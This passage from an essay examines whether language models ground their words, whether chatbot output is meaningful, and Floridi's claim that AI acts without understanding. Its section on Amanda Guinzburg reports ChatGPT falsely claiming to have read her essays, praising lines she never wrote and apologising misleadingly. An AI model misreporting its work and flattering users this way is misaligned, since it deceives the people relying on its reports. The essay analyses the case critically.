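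The objection that a robot only processes representations may also rule out grounding in people. Light stops at Alice's retina, and her brain receives electrical signals. If a system that receives signals from things cannot have grounding, neither can Alice. Floridi and colleagues also apply the standard unevenly. They say that looking at a map strengthens Alice's connection to Paris, but that a model processing an image of the same map only receives more human-made content.

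One response is to deny that human contact with the world consists of representations. Cojocariu thinks that even very simple minds connect to their surroundings without representing them, through encounters that matter to the organism. This would distinguish Alice from a camera, but it requires a contested theory of perception that Floridi and colleagues do not defend. Another response is that Alice's perception is conscious and the robot's is not. The argument would then depend on consciousness rather than on where a system's data come from, and it would need a reason to think that only a conscious system can refer to things.

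### Are social norms enough?

Some philosophers think social practice is all the grounding language requires. Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, argues that the grounding problem does not apply to language models. He rejects the idea that words get their meaning by being matched with objects. In his view, "This is a dog" has a meaning and "tkr br drkg" does not because English speakers have norms for when to say only the first. These norms leave patterns in what people write, and he thinks a model can infer the norms from the patterns.

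He illustrates this by adding two more islanders to Bender and Koller's story, both experts at fighting off bears with sticks who talk about nothing else. An octopus that had listened to them long enough could tell A how to deal with the bear, although it had never come across a stick.

Gubelmann also thinks that Harnad's problem belongs to a particular theory of the mind, on which thinking consists of handling unspoken inner symbols. Nobody uses such symbols in public, so their meaning has to come from something other than social norms. He sees no reason to believe that language models contain such symbols, but says he would have to reconsider if researchers found a reason. Researchers have since learned to trace and adjust features inside large models, and these might be such a reason if they turn out to combine the way symbols do.

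Floridi and colleagues reply that people use language models within social practices, but that the models don't take part in them. They cite the philosopher Robert Brandom, on whom Gubelmann also relies. Brandom holds that making a claim means taking on a commitment that others can hold you to. Floridi and colleagues say that a model makes no such commitment when it produces "Paris is the capital of France", and that a user who passes the claim on is responsible for it. They add that training on human feedback is not an exchange of reasons, because it changes the model's parameters but the model cannot consider whether the criticism was fair.

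Floridi and colleagues are wrong to present Gubelmann as relying on training with human feedback. His argument depends on patterns in ordinary text, so it would also apply to the base model of 2020. Their point about commitment is stronger, and one of Gubelmann's own footnotes supports it. He says that following a norm, as opposed to merely acting in line with it, requires being able to decide not to follow it. With factual claims, this often means being able to lie, which Floridi and colleagues deny a model can really do.

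Gubelmann can accept this because he claims only that a model can learn what expressions mean by inferring the norms for their use. He leaves open whether it understands them. An anthropologist can learn the norms of a religious ceremony without taking part. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) notes that Searle's objection can also be put as a denial that language models are the kind of thing that can enter into meaningful relations with speakers. So two people can agree that a community's practices give words their meaning and still disagree about whether a model has to be a member.

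### Harnad's robot

Floridi and colleagues took the idea that models are parasites from Harnad, whose *Language writ large* discusses how verbal grounding depends on sensorimotor grounding. Harnad responded to their paper within the month in *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* (2025). He agrees that language models have no grounding and exploit text from people who have it, but he calls the experience arrow a "pale abstraction" of what grounding requires. He thinks that seeing and naming things is not enough, and that a system must have learned by trial and error to *do* the right thing with the right kind of thing.

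He therefore distinguishes two versions of the Turing test. T2 requires a machine to converse as people do, and T3 also requires it to have a robot body and deal with the world as people do. He says that language models pass T2 by cheating, using a vast set of crib notes that Turing did not consider. He prefers this description to saying that they circumvent the grounding problem, although under both descriptions the models owe their success to human text.

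Harnad also repeats that a definition helps only a learner who already has some directly grounded words. If he is right, Alice can learn what a quark is from a book, but a model cannot. Harnad explains what first-hand contact contributes, which makes this a better argument than the missing arrow, but Piantadosi and Hill would deny its premise.

He adds that a teacher's words need not be grounded for the teacher. A person can learn about quarks from a language model just as she can from a textbook, because the grounding that matters is her own. Floridi and colleagues likewise think models can be useful intermediaries between people and what others have written.

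Searle and Harnad disagree about robots. Searle thought adding a camera would only send more symbols into the Chinese Room. In *Language writ large*, Harnad replies that Searle could run a chatbot's program himself without understanding Chinese, but could not become a robot by running its program, because sensing and moving are not just computation. A robot that passed T3, the robotic version of the Turing test, would have grounding by Harnad's standard. Current robots are far from passing, though one that learns by trial and error to tell cups from bowls seems to have begun the kind of learning he describes. Floridi and colleagues consider it contentious whether any sensorimotor connection could be enough for grounding.

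Below his comment, Harnad posted a dialogue with Anthropic's model Claude in which he calls "experience" a "weasel-word". He says that grounding requires a system to interact with things in the right ways, but not necessarily to feel anything. But in *Language writ large* he says that it feels like something to understand a sentence, and that nobody can explain why a fully grounded robot would need that feeling. He can therefore agree with Floridi that a robot might lack something that people have when they understand, and still hold that its word "cup" refers to cups. To deny that the robot's word refers to cups, Floridi and colleagues would need to explain why a word cannot refer to anything unless its user has feelings.

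## Can a chatbot's sentence be meaningful if the chatbot means nothing by it?

Someone asks a chatbot for the capital of Spain, and it replies "Madrid is the capital of Spain." Most users would call this true without a second thought. But several influential theories of language base the meaning of words on what their speaker intends, and these theories seem to imply that the reply says nothing, true or false. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, state the puzzle as three claims that can't all be true:

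1. What chatbots write is meaningful.
2. Words are meaningful only if whoever produces them has the right intentions to communicate.
3. Chatbots have no such intentions.

### Why meaning seems to need a speaker's intention

In 1957 Grice proposed that a speaker means something by an utterance if she intends it to affect her audience's state of mind, and intends this to happen because they recognise her intention. The friend who remarks that Madrid is the capital of Spain wants the traveller to notice the booking mistake by working out why anyone would say so. This is a theory of speaker meaning, but Grice hoped to explain linguistic meaning in the same terms. As Stone and Stojnić explain, later philosophers relied on intentions even to settle which words a person has used. "Racket" is two English words, one for sports equipment and one for a loud noise. According to David Kaplan, someone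 who says "He noticed a weird racket in the closet" has used whichever of the two he intended.

Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye turn this tradition against chatbots in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The same string of letters can express many different things, and nothing in the letters decides between them.
2. What decides is what the speaker intends and believes about her words.
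3. A language model has no such intentions or beliefs.
4. So nothing decides what a model's words mean, and they mean nothing.

To support step 2, Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe a woman, Sita, who sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is a bat (the animal) and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is the kind of bat used in sport and thinks she is talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most of us to judge that what she said is false, because she was talking about the animal.

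They then extend the point to unambiguous words. Any set of marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so a speaker has to latch on to the conventions of one of them. They allow that a speaker's intention can be implicit, so people don't have to think about conventions before they speak. In Sita's case, this means that she has a separate concept for each kind of bat and that a thought containing one of them causes her to say the sentence.

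This makes step 3 partly a claim about what happens inside a network, and one of their reasons for it is weak. They say a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about. That is true only of the vector that enters the first layer. Later layers adjust each vector to the surrounding words, and Stone and Stojnić cite strong evidence that the adjusted vectors distinguish word senses. A model may therefore have something like Sita's two concepts. A better reason they give is that Sita could word her answer in many ways that all express the same belief. A model draws its tokens partly at random and can give inconsistent answers to the same question, so it's less clear that its answers express any belief.

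Stone and Stojnić also doubt that chatbots have communicative intentions, although they think their output is meaningful. Post-training rewards particular texts in particular conversations, so nothing ensures that a chatbot consistently aims to convey one claim rather than another. The rewards also reflect what a large group of raters liked, whereas Grice's theory requires an aim directed at the mind of the person in the conversation.

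Ostertag makes a weaker claim than Hattiangadi and Schoubye do. In his reply to Mandelkern and Linzen, he argues only that a word's history isn't enough to make it refer. The history of "water" leads back to oxygen as surely as to H₂O, so it can't explain why the word refers to one and not the other. He accepts that a model's words could refer if models had intentions to refer, or if reference didn't require speakers to defer to other people's usage, but he doubts both. He had gone further in *Meaning by Courtesy* (2023), a response to a proposal to train GPT-3 on a few academics' papers so that it could write new ones. There he argued that such text is coherent only to the reader, who wrongly assumes that someone wrote it in good faith and may therefore overlook falsehoods.

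Titus (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, argues without relying on Grice that a system understands language only if we can explain its behaviour by what its internal states mean. She thinks models fail this test, because words with related meanings tend to occur together and statistics about their positions are enough to explain the output. This is a conclusion about understanding, so someone could accept it and still think the output is meaningful English. Her conclusion also depends on evidence, since she agreed that tests of a network's internal workings could show sensitivity to meaning but found the results available in 2023 unconvincing. Later work tracing how large models reach their answers is relevant to her test but still incomplete.

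### Changing the theory to fit the chatbot

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) accept the ordinary user's verdict and reject the claim that chatbots have no communicative intentions. They think philosophers built their theories of meaning around human speakers and should "de-anthropomorphize" those theories to fit other language users too. They hold that anyone can observe ChatGPT understanding a question about a capital and answering it. From this they argue that it is a full linguistic agent, as part of a larger claim about its mind.

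In a 2021 book, Cappelen and Dever proposed that a word a system produces can refer to the main source of the information associated with that word in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that the main source for "Muhammad" might be a famous boxer, so a chatbot telling some other Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer. This is a good objection to a rule that gives each string of letters one source, but it is weaker if the network represents different Muhammads separately, as it seems to do for the senses of ambiguous words.

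Cappelen and Dever, like Rapaport, reject the argument that a model *just* completes text. A hundred-dollar bill is made of linen and cotton fibres, but it is also worth a hundred dollars. The comparison helps more with the question of meaning than with the question of minds, because the bill gets its value from how people treat such bills and needs no thoughts of its own.

Stone and Stojnić complain that Cappelen and Dever never explain what a communicative intention would be in a system like ChatGPT, or where exactly Grice went wrong. The impression that a chatbot understands, which Cappelen and Dever start from, is also weak evidence by itself. Joseph Weizenbaum reported that users of his chatbot ELIZA felt they were talking to a sympathetic person.

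### How words can mean something the speaker did not intend

Stone and Stojnić reject the requirement for intentions, even for people. They think a proper theory of human language already covers chatbots without assuming that chatbots have minds.

Their account starts with how people produce words. Psychologists describe a mental lexicon, a network with an entry for each word a person knows. Thinking of a dog activates the entry for "dog" and, through it, related entries such as "cat", "bark" and "bone". The most active entry is selected, and later stages give it a grammatical form and a sound. The process is automatic and sometimes selects the wrong entry, as when a tennis player asks for a "tennis bat". The selected entry determines which word the player has used, even if he intended a different one.

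Two people have the same word if each learned it through a chain of speakers that goes back to the same coining. The "racket" used in sports and the "racket" that means noise are different words because the first comes through French from an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, while the second began in Middle English as an imitation of the sound. Once someone has produced a word, the conventions of the language supply its meaning.

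A model learns its words from text that people wrote, so its "racket" has the same history as ours. During training, the penalty for bad predictions pushes the vectors for "racket" in one direction when "tennis" or "serve" is nearby, and in another when "din" or "banging" is. The network ends up with something like two lexicon entries for "racket", and one of them is active when it writes the word. If the wind carved "racket" in the sand, the marks wouldn't be a word, because they didn't come from an entry in a lexicon. Stone and Stojnić compare a chatbot with a chess program, whose output counts as chess moves even though the program doesn't form an intention to follow the rules.

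Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that what Sita said was false. The account implies the same, because she selected the word for the animal. Her example therefore can't show whether intention or selection settles the meaning. Testing that requires cases in which the two differ, and Stone and Stojnić offer several.

| What the speaker has in mind | What the speaker produces | What the words mean |
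|---|---|---|
| Cats belong to the cat family | "Rats belong to the family felidae" | A false claim about rats |
| Mary, in Room 9, needs her medication at six | "She should receive her medication in two hours", said while pointing at Room 9 | Jane, who has swapped rooms with Mary, should get it at seven, because the doctor's watch stopped at four and it is now five |
| A child should remember a school test | "Don't forget the test at 4pm", sent to a nurse by mistake | A patient needs a test at four |

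The slip about rats is the most convincing example. A quiz contestant who made it would lose the point even if everyone realised what had happened. The sentence must therefore be false, and so meaningful, though the contestant never intended to say "rats". The text message is less convincing, because the doctor did intend every word of it. Someone who thinks meaning depends on the speaker's intentions can say that the message was about the school test all along and that the nurse misunderstood it.

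Defenders of intentions can also reply that slips count as language only because people usually say what they intend. A chatbot with no intentions could not meet this condition itself. But it uses English, whose conventions come from people who do have intentions, and Stone and Stojnić require only that it act in accordance with those conventions.

Pronouns are harder, because no convention assigns "she" to a particular person. Stone and Stojnić argue that conventions about how sentences connect determine whom a pronoun refers to. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" is Phil if Liz was reacting to the tickling, and Stanley if the sentence compares what Phil and Liz each did to Stanley. They think a speaker's intention can't override such rules. Their evidence is "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her", which people hear as a mistake.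 The parallel structure ties "her" to Reagan, even though the sentence would make sense if "her" were Thatcher. It still sounds wrong after the speaker explains that "her" was meant to be Thatcher.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give a harder example: "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." Either woman could be wearing either woman's glasses. Stone and Stojnić can answer that the text has several possible structures, and that each one determines whom "she" and "her" refer to. But then something must determine which structure a chatbot has produced. Stone and Stojnić cite evidence that networks separate the senses of a word, but for the structure of a passage they cite only the general coherence of chatbots' replies. Some of a chatbot's sentences may therefore have no definite meaning. "Madrid is the capital of Spain" avoids this problem because it contains no pronouns.

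### The essays that ChatGPT had not read

In June 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg published screenshots of a conversation in which she asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. ChatGPT wrote that it would read and judge them as an editor would. She sent a link to the first, which ChatGPT called "stunning". When she asked whether it was really reading her work, it replied "I am actually reading them—every word" and praised lines about Madonna and Instagram that she had never written. It had not retrieved any of the essays. Its apology admitted that it had not seen one particular essay but implied that it had read others.

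Stone and Stojnić use this conversation to argue that when we criticize what a chatbot says, we assume that its words have meaning. "I am actually reading them" can be false only if it means something, and we couldn't call the reply about the "stunning" piece flattery without knowing what it means. They stress that calling the output meaningful does not endorse it.

Sceptics such as Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that readers give a model's output an "ersatz" meaning by pretending that a competent speaker produced it. On this view, a hallucination is a sentence whose most natural interpretation is false. Sceptics can therefore criticise ChatGPT's replies without granting that they are meaningful, but the difference between ersatz and real meaning becomes very small. The "most natural interpretation" is just what the words ordinarily mean in English. If everyone can use that interpretation to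 sort the true replies from the false ones, it's hard to see what the replies lack, apart from ChatGPT having meant them.

The example also weakens Ostertag's warning that readers who treat generated text as meaningful will overlook its falsehoods. Guinzburg caught ChatGPT's falsehoods by taking its replies literally and comparing them with her essays. Stone and Stojnić's argument shows at most that what ChatGPT wrote was false, not that it lied, because they don't assume that a chatbot asserts anything.

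### Libraries and invented names

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, explore another way for text to have meaning when whatever produces it has no mind. A library, unlike a librarian, has no beliefs or intentions, but it passes on what people have written. If a page falls out of a Shakespeare biography and drifts into a faulty photocopier, "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet, because the copy comes from the biographer's words. Lederman and Mahowald call this derivative meaning.

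Unlike a photocopier, a language model mostly writes new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald therefore imagine a program that replaces the names in a sentence with other names from its collection of texts. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This is false but meaningful, even if nobody has thought it before, because the words get their meanings from earlier uses and the sentence keeps the structure of the original. A program that drew single words at random might also print a sentence about Shakespeare's birth, but only by luck, and nothing would connect the words. Lederman and Mahowald think language models are more like the name-swapping program, because models trained on intelligible text reliably produce intelligible text, and would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish.

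Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that models respond only to statistical stand-ins for intelligibility. As with the two planets, training would produce the same network if people wrote the same sentences but meant different things by them. This is true, but a photocopier also responds only to marks on paper and would make the same copies whatever the writer meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies are meaningful, so their objection doesn't show that a model's sentences can't have derivative meaning.

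Lederman and Mahowald raise a more serious problem themselves. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, invent a name for that person and give true facts without revealing who it was. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably nobody in the training text had ever called him that, so GPT-4 can't have copied the reference. Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups of people whose intentions might give the name its reference instead.

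| Whose intentions | The difficulty |
|---|---|
| People who rated answers in post-training | A model without post-training could probably do the task too |
| The developers | A team might build the same network only to measure how probable sentences are, and its output would seem just as meaningful |
| The user who wrote the prompt | A random text generator could have produced the same prompt by chance |
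| The reader | A reader could understand words carved by the wind equally well, but they would mean nothing |

Lederman and Mahowald find the appeal to readers the most promising of these, but they think it may be simpler to say that GPT-4 intended the name to stand for Robespierre. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs and intentions if and only if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald argue that anyone who gives this view some credence should become more confident that models have intentions, though they don't try to prove the view itself.

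Stone and Stojnić respond by imagining a human player of the same game who has Paul Barras in mind but misremembers the history and gives facts that fit Robespierre. They say the text is still about Robespierre. But if the player then revealed that the answer was Barras, most of us would complain that the clues were wrong rather than insist that Marion Starlight had been Robespierre all along. This suggests that what a new name refers to depends on whom its inventor had in mind, at least when the inventor is a person. In GPT-4's case, nothing besides the clues may have linked the name to Robespierre, or the network may have represented him as the answer before it wrote the first clue. Researchers could look for such a representation inside a model, though finding one wouldn't show that the model had a communicative intention in Grice's sense.

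### How much Floridi and Chiriatti can accept

Floridi and Chiriatti could now borrow an account of where GPT-3's "semantic artefacts" get their meaning that doesn't require the model to understand anything. Lederman and Mahowald trace the meaning to the people who wrote the training text, while Stone and Stojnić trace it to the conventions of the language and require only that the model select words with the right history. Lederman and Mahowald explicitly allow that models may understand nothing, since photocopiers also produce meaningful text without understanding it. Neither explanation depends on post-training, so both should apply to the GPT-3 of 2020.

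Floridi and Chiriatti would have to reject Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument, because it would make GPT-3's recipes and summaries meaningless. They would also have to give up part of the comparison with a typewriter. A typewriter doesn't choose the words, whereas on Stone and Stojnić's account a model has to select the right "racket" for the context. This is a small concession, because Stone and Stojnić would attribute the same ordinary meaning to the output of a mindless program that stitched together passages from a collection of texts.

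Floridi's 2025 account fits less well where it leaves the meaning to the reader, because it then needs a reason why words carved by the wind aren't meaningful. His claim that models reuse human authors' connections to the world is more useful here because it is close to derivative meaning.

Invented names are the hardest case for anyone who thinks the output is meaningful but the machine doesn't understand it. If the best explanation of the name "Marion Starlight" is that GPT-4 intended it to refer to Robespierre, then GPT-4 meant something by it, and Floridi and Chiriatti would have to explain how a system could do that without understanding anything.

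## Can a machine solve problems without understanding anything?

Floridi thinks a machine can do much of what we do with language and still understand nothing. He calls this decoupling, because AI has separated acting successfully from needing to be intelligent. The idea comes from his work since 2017 on how digital technology splits things that used to go together. Someone on a video call, for example, is present at a meeting in one city while sitting in another. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023), Floridi applied the idea to ChatGPT and similar systems, arguing that they work statistically on the form of texts to do what people do by grasping meaning.

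### Agency without intelligence

"Agency" has a minimal sense here. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) lists three features that Floridi and J. W. Sanders required of an artificial agent in 2004: it and its surroundings affect each other, it can work without direct outside control, and it learns from past interactions. None of these requires beliefs or even goals. A sea wave isn't an agent because it can't learn to change or improve its effects. Floridi says ChatGPT can, because its developers improved its replies through reinforcement learning (training by reward).

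In 2025 Floridi developed this into the thesis that things as different as animals, people and companies can have agency, and that AI is a new form of agency, not intelligence. Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, a summary of one of his lectures, describes AI systems as solving problems "without any understanding, intention, or genuine reasoning".

In another trick question from the 2023 paper, Floridi asked ChatGPT for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter. The answer is Laura, but ChatGPT missed this, and Floridi called its reply "kindly idiotic". He took it to illustrate a mechanism that handles text without understanding any of it. But he added that such errors tend to disappear after people discover them, like security flaws in software.

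Floridi also considered the phrase "stochastic parrot", which Bender and others had used for language models in 2021. He found it only partly apt, because real parrots have an intelligence that AI lacks and, more importantly, because language models combine the contents of their training texts in new ways rather than just repeating them or putting pieces side by side. He preferred to compare the models with lazy students who take a little from each of a dozen references and hand in a coherent essay without having understood much or added anything. This comparison may concede more than he wanted, since even a lazy student has to understand the references a little to write a coherent essay from them.

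Some critics accept half of the thesis. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, the philosopher van Lier holds that language models have some intelligence but doubts that they are agents, because it should be possible for things to be "up to" an agent. In *Can artificial agents act?*, Striano grants that they solve problems but replies that whether this counts as intelligence probably depends on how we define the term.

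In a conversation published by the online magazine Public Seminar (2025), Floridi used a dishwasher as his example instead of the robotic lawnmower, and said that we can learn "nothing" about a process from its result. He also holds that no current AI system understands anything. If the first claim is right, he can't use ChatGPT's mistake about Laura to support the second. He has to show that the process lacks something that understanding requires, and philosophers disagree about what understanding requires.

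### Understanding as ability

Functionalists define a mental state by the job it does. Pain, for example, is the state that injury causes and that makes an animal pull away and avoid the same thing later. Understanding a question would be a state that lets someone answer it, rephrase it and notice when an answer is wrong. Functionalists argue that very different materials can do the same job. Most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms, but few people conclude from this that it can't feel pain. Functionalists likewise see no reason why being made of silicon should rule out understanding.

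On this view, a language model understands to the extent that it has the relevant abilities, which may differ from topic to topic. A model that correctly answers the question about Laura but not the one about Tom's father's only son has learned less than a model that answers both. Functionalists can also require the right internal organisation, so they don't have to credit Blockhead with understanding, since it only looks up its replies.

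Vladimír Havlík, in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, argues that current models duplicate understanding rather than merely simulate it. Searle used this distinction against AI, pointing out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet. However, a simulated addition is an addition, and a program that simulates a chess player really plays chess. Havlík's argument requires understanding to be more like addition than like rain. If understanding consists in relating and using expressions in the right ways, then a system that does this really understands. But Searle denies that understanding consists in this, so calling what the models do duplication doesn't settle the disagreement.

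### Understanding as the best explanation

Interpretationists attribute beliefs to a system wherever this explains its behaviour well, so they don't need to know how it works inside. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose account is the best known, pointed out that the practical way to predict a chess computer is to assume that it wants to win and knows the rules. We treat other people the same way when we decide that a friend has understood a joke without inspecting her brain.

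An interpretationist decides whether a language model understands by comparing explanations of its answers. Nobody could work out by hand, from billions of parameters, how a current model will answer a question about Laura's family, but we can predict the answer by assuming that the model understands the question. But if a model names Sydney as Australia's capital because people write about Sydney more, word frequencies explain the mistake better than any belief about Australia. An interpretationist should therefore conclude that the same model understands some topics and not others.

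Cappelen and Dever reach a stronger conclusion without relying on this theory, or on functionalism. To their observation that ChatGPT understands and answers questions, they add a series of links:

1. Anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it.
2. Anything that knows something also believes it.
3. Answering a question is an action, and anything that acts has intentions.
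4. Anything with intentions has goals, and choosing actions to reach them takes reasoning.

They claim only that each of these links is a reasonable inference, not that it holds by definition. They also warn against inferring from a system's mistakes that it has no mind. Small children give irrelevant answers, make things up and walk away in the middle of a conversation, yet nobody doubts that they have thoughts. Floridi's use of the question about Laura is open to this objection.

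Floridi can reply that we learned these links from people and animals, in which answering, knowing and intending do occur together. Decoupling is the claim that machines can answer without knowing or intending anything. Cappelen and Dever's list can't refute this claim, because it depends on the links holding in machines too. But Floridi also needs an argument that they don't.

Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang argue in *Why ChatGPT Doesn't Think* (2024) that ChatGPT lacks the rationality that thinking requires. Their first premise is that if ChatGPT thinks, it is rational, in the sense that it responds correctly to its evidence. Their second is that if ChatGPT thinks, it does not respond correctly to its evidence. It follows that ChatGPT doesn't think. The argument has no premise about silicon, bodies or consciousness, so someone who rejects Searle's view can still accept it.

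People often ignore good evidence and are still thinking when they do, so the first premise has to allow for this. A modest version would require only that a thinker respond correctly much of the time, or be able to. The second premise is then about how a particular system behaves, and may be true of one model and false of its successor. A model that abandons a correct answer because the user sounds annoyed is evidence for the second premise, while one that finds and repairs a gap in its own proof is evidence against it, at least for mathematics.

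### Consciousness, life and other people

Someone can check every line of a proof and still feel that she doesn't see why the theorem is true. Later it may suddenly make sense, although she has learned no new steps. People who think understanding requires consciousness take this feeling seriously. If they are right, a language model that has no conscious experience understands nothing, however good its proofs are.

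But the feeling of understanding is unreliable. People can feel sure of a proof and then find a mistake in it. They can also solve problems without that feeling. The mathematician Henri Poincaré recalled that one of his best ideas came to him as he stepped onto a bus, in the middle of a conversation about something else, and he wasn't aware of whatever work had produced it. So defenders of the conscious view have to explain what the experience adds to a mathematician's ability, or accept that understanding is valuable for some other reason. Cappelen and Dever leave consciousness out of their book because they find it too hard and aren't sure the word refers to a single thing. They think we can study belief and reasoning without addressing consciousness, as researchers do with animals.

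A related view ties understanding to life. An organism has to keep repairing and feeding itself, so things can go well or badly for it, and it has its own reasons to be right about the world. A program has only the targets that people give it. *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) defends a similar conclusion about agency, that artificial "agents" are not proper agents and won't become so, which would undermine even the agency that Floridi grants to AI. The view explains well why a bacterium has a stake in finding sugar, but it is less clear why understanding a theorem about prime numbers requires a stake in staying alive.

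Carlos Montemayor replied to the excitement about GPT-3 in *Language and Intelligence* (2021), published in the same journal as Floridi and Chiriatti's paper. He argues that conversation depends on joint attention, in which speakers attend to the same things and know that they are doing so. If a woman at a bus stop says "Not again", her companion has to notice what she is looking at and why it matters to them both. A system that only matches a reply to a query doesn't do this, so in Montemayor's view it shows clever automation rather than linguistic intelligence.

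Murray Shanahan makes a similar point in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). A model may have learned that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is", but Shanahan says this isn't the same as knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. We say that people know such things because they share a world with us, where they can look at a map, take a trip or find out that they were wrong. He mainly warns against careless use of words like "know", and his warning applies best to a base model. Connecting a model to cameras, tools and people would make these words more appropriate. Montemayor's requirement is harder to meet, because a system that sees a bus through a camera still isn't attending to it *with* anyone.

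### How could anyone tell?

These are views about what understanding is. Each also suggests a way of finding out whether a model has it.

| Understanding is | Evidence that a model has it |
|---|---|
| a set of abilities | success on new and reworded problems, from an internal organisation that explains the success |
| whatever best explains behaviour | predictions that assume understanding do better than predictions that don't |
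| a conscious grasp | a tested theory of consciousness that also applies to machines |
| an activity of living things | the system maintains itself and has something to lose |
| part of a shared life | it keeps track of the same things as other people, over time and in what it does |

What understanding is can differ from the evidence we use to detect it. Someone who thinks understanding requires consciousness still judges her neighbour's understanding of a question by the answers. She is entitled to do this because her neighbour has a brain like hers and learned to talk in the same way. With a language model she has only the answers, and even a moving description of what understanding feels like is weak evidence, because the model learned from people who wrote such descriptions. She may reasonably conclude that she can't tell whether the model understands, which is a different conclusion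 from Floridi's.

The opposite mistake is to define understanding by whatever is easiest to measure. A high exam score is evidence of the abilities a functionalist has in mind, but a model could also get one by memorising the questions.

### The mathematics of November 2026

Two results from the same week make decoupling harder to judge. The first concerns polyhedra, shapes with flat sides, which mathematicians study in any number of dimensions. An ant walking along the edges of an ordinary cube needs three edges to reach the opposite corner. Early in the history of linear programming, a method for finding the best plan under given limits, Hirsch asked whether an ant on a shape with *n* sides in *d* dimensions can always get from any corner to any other in at most *n* − *d* edges. For the cube, this gives 6 − 3 = 3. Huiberts recounts in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly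 poly LP!* that Francisco Santos found a shape in 2010 on which the longest trip, even by the shortest route, takes 1.05 times that many edges.

Mathematicians then turned to a weaker claim, the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which is that some fixed polynomial in *n* and *d*, perhaps one as large as *n*⁵*d*⁵, is always enough. Huiberts says that specialists disagreed about whether it was true and most would not have bet either way. The mathematician Gil Kalai ran an open online collaboration on it in 2010. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (2026), he reports that OpenAI released a disproof on 24 November 2026, one of many recent AI-driven results.

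The disproof describes a family of shapes on which the longest trip eventually outgrows every polynomial. This means that no version of the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear programming, can be fast on every problem if it only moves from corner to corner, as the textbook form does. The practical effect is small, because real programs use other techniques and the smallest shape in the construction has about 10 to the power of 10¹⁹ dimensions.

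The other result is about the cheapest way to connect a network. Suppose a company wants to link some towns by cable and knows the price of each possible connection. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of cables that joins every town. The fastest known method that used no random choices took time proportional to the size of the network multiplied by a factor that grows so slowly that it stays below five for any network anyone could build. For decades nobody could remove that factor.

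Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a method without the extra factor on 23 November. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) quotes them as saying that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely OpenAI's 6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They checked the work, then simplified and clarified it. The computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson, had spent about two years on the same problem.

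Floridi's lazy student doesn't fit these cases, because the results were new and there were no references to copy them from. The dishwasher doesn't fit well either, and nor would a calculator. A dishwasher can clean plates and a calculator can add without understanding because their designers understood how to do it. Nobody could have designed the new spanning-tree method into a machine before November 2026, because nobody knew it.

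Evolution is a better precedent for Floridi. It produced eyes and wings without any designer who understood optics or flight, and Dennett called such achievements "competence without comprehension". So a hard problem can sometimes be solved without anyone understanding it. Evolution does this by trying enormous numbers of variations on living animals over millions of years. Training a network is somewhat similar, since it keeps whatever lowers the penalty. But training hadn't rewarded the model for finding the spanning-tree method. The model had to come up with it afterwards, when the researchers gave it the problem.

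### Blank puzzle pieces

In the Public Seminar conversation, Floridi offers an analogy that could cover such cases. An AI system assembles a million-piece jigsaw puzzle on a transparent screen while a person watches from the other side. On the system's side all the pieces are white, and it only matches their shapes. The person sees Raphael's *School of Athens* appear and concludes that the system must know what sky and buildings look like. Floridi thinks our age will be remembered for discovering how much syntax can do in tasks we thought required semantics.

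Mathematics seems to support Floridi's view, because a proof's validity depends only on its form. Lean, a program that checks proofs, verified the disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, and nobody thinks Lean understands polyhedra.

Finding a proof, though, can take far more computation than checking one. A puzzle with a million pieces has about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs of pieces, and each pair can meet in 16 ways, because any of the four sides of one piece can meet any of the four sides of the other. A computer making a billion comparisons a second could do all 8 × 10¹² in a little over two hours. But if a proof takes 100 steps, with only 20 options at each step, there are 20¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰, possible sequences. A computer trying a billion sequences a second since the Big Bang would have tried about 4 × 10²⁶ of them.

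A jigsaw solver also finds out at once whether two pieces fit. In mathematics, most valid steps lead nowhere and the few that help can't be identified by their form, so something in the model must have guided it towards useful steps. Floridi can call this a learned statistical pattern, and in a broad sense it must have been one. But a sense of which steps are worth trying is also much of what we mean by a mathematician's understanding of a problem, and the analogy with blank jigsaw pieces doesn't show that such a pattern is different from understanding.

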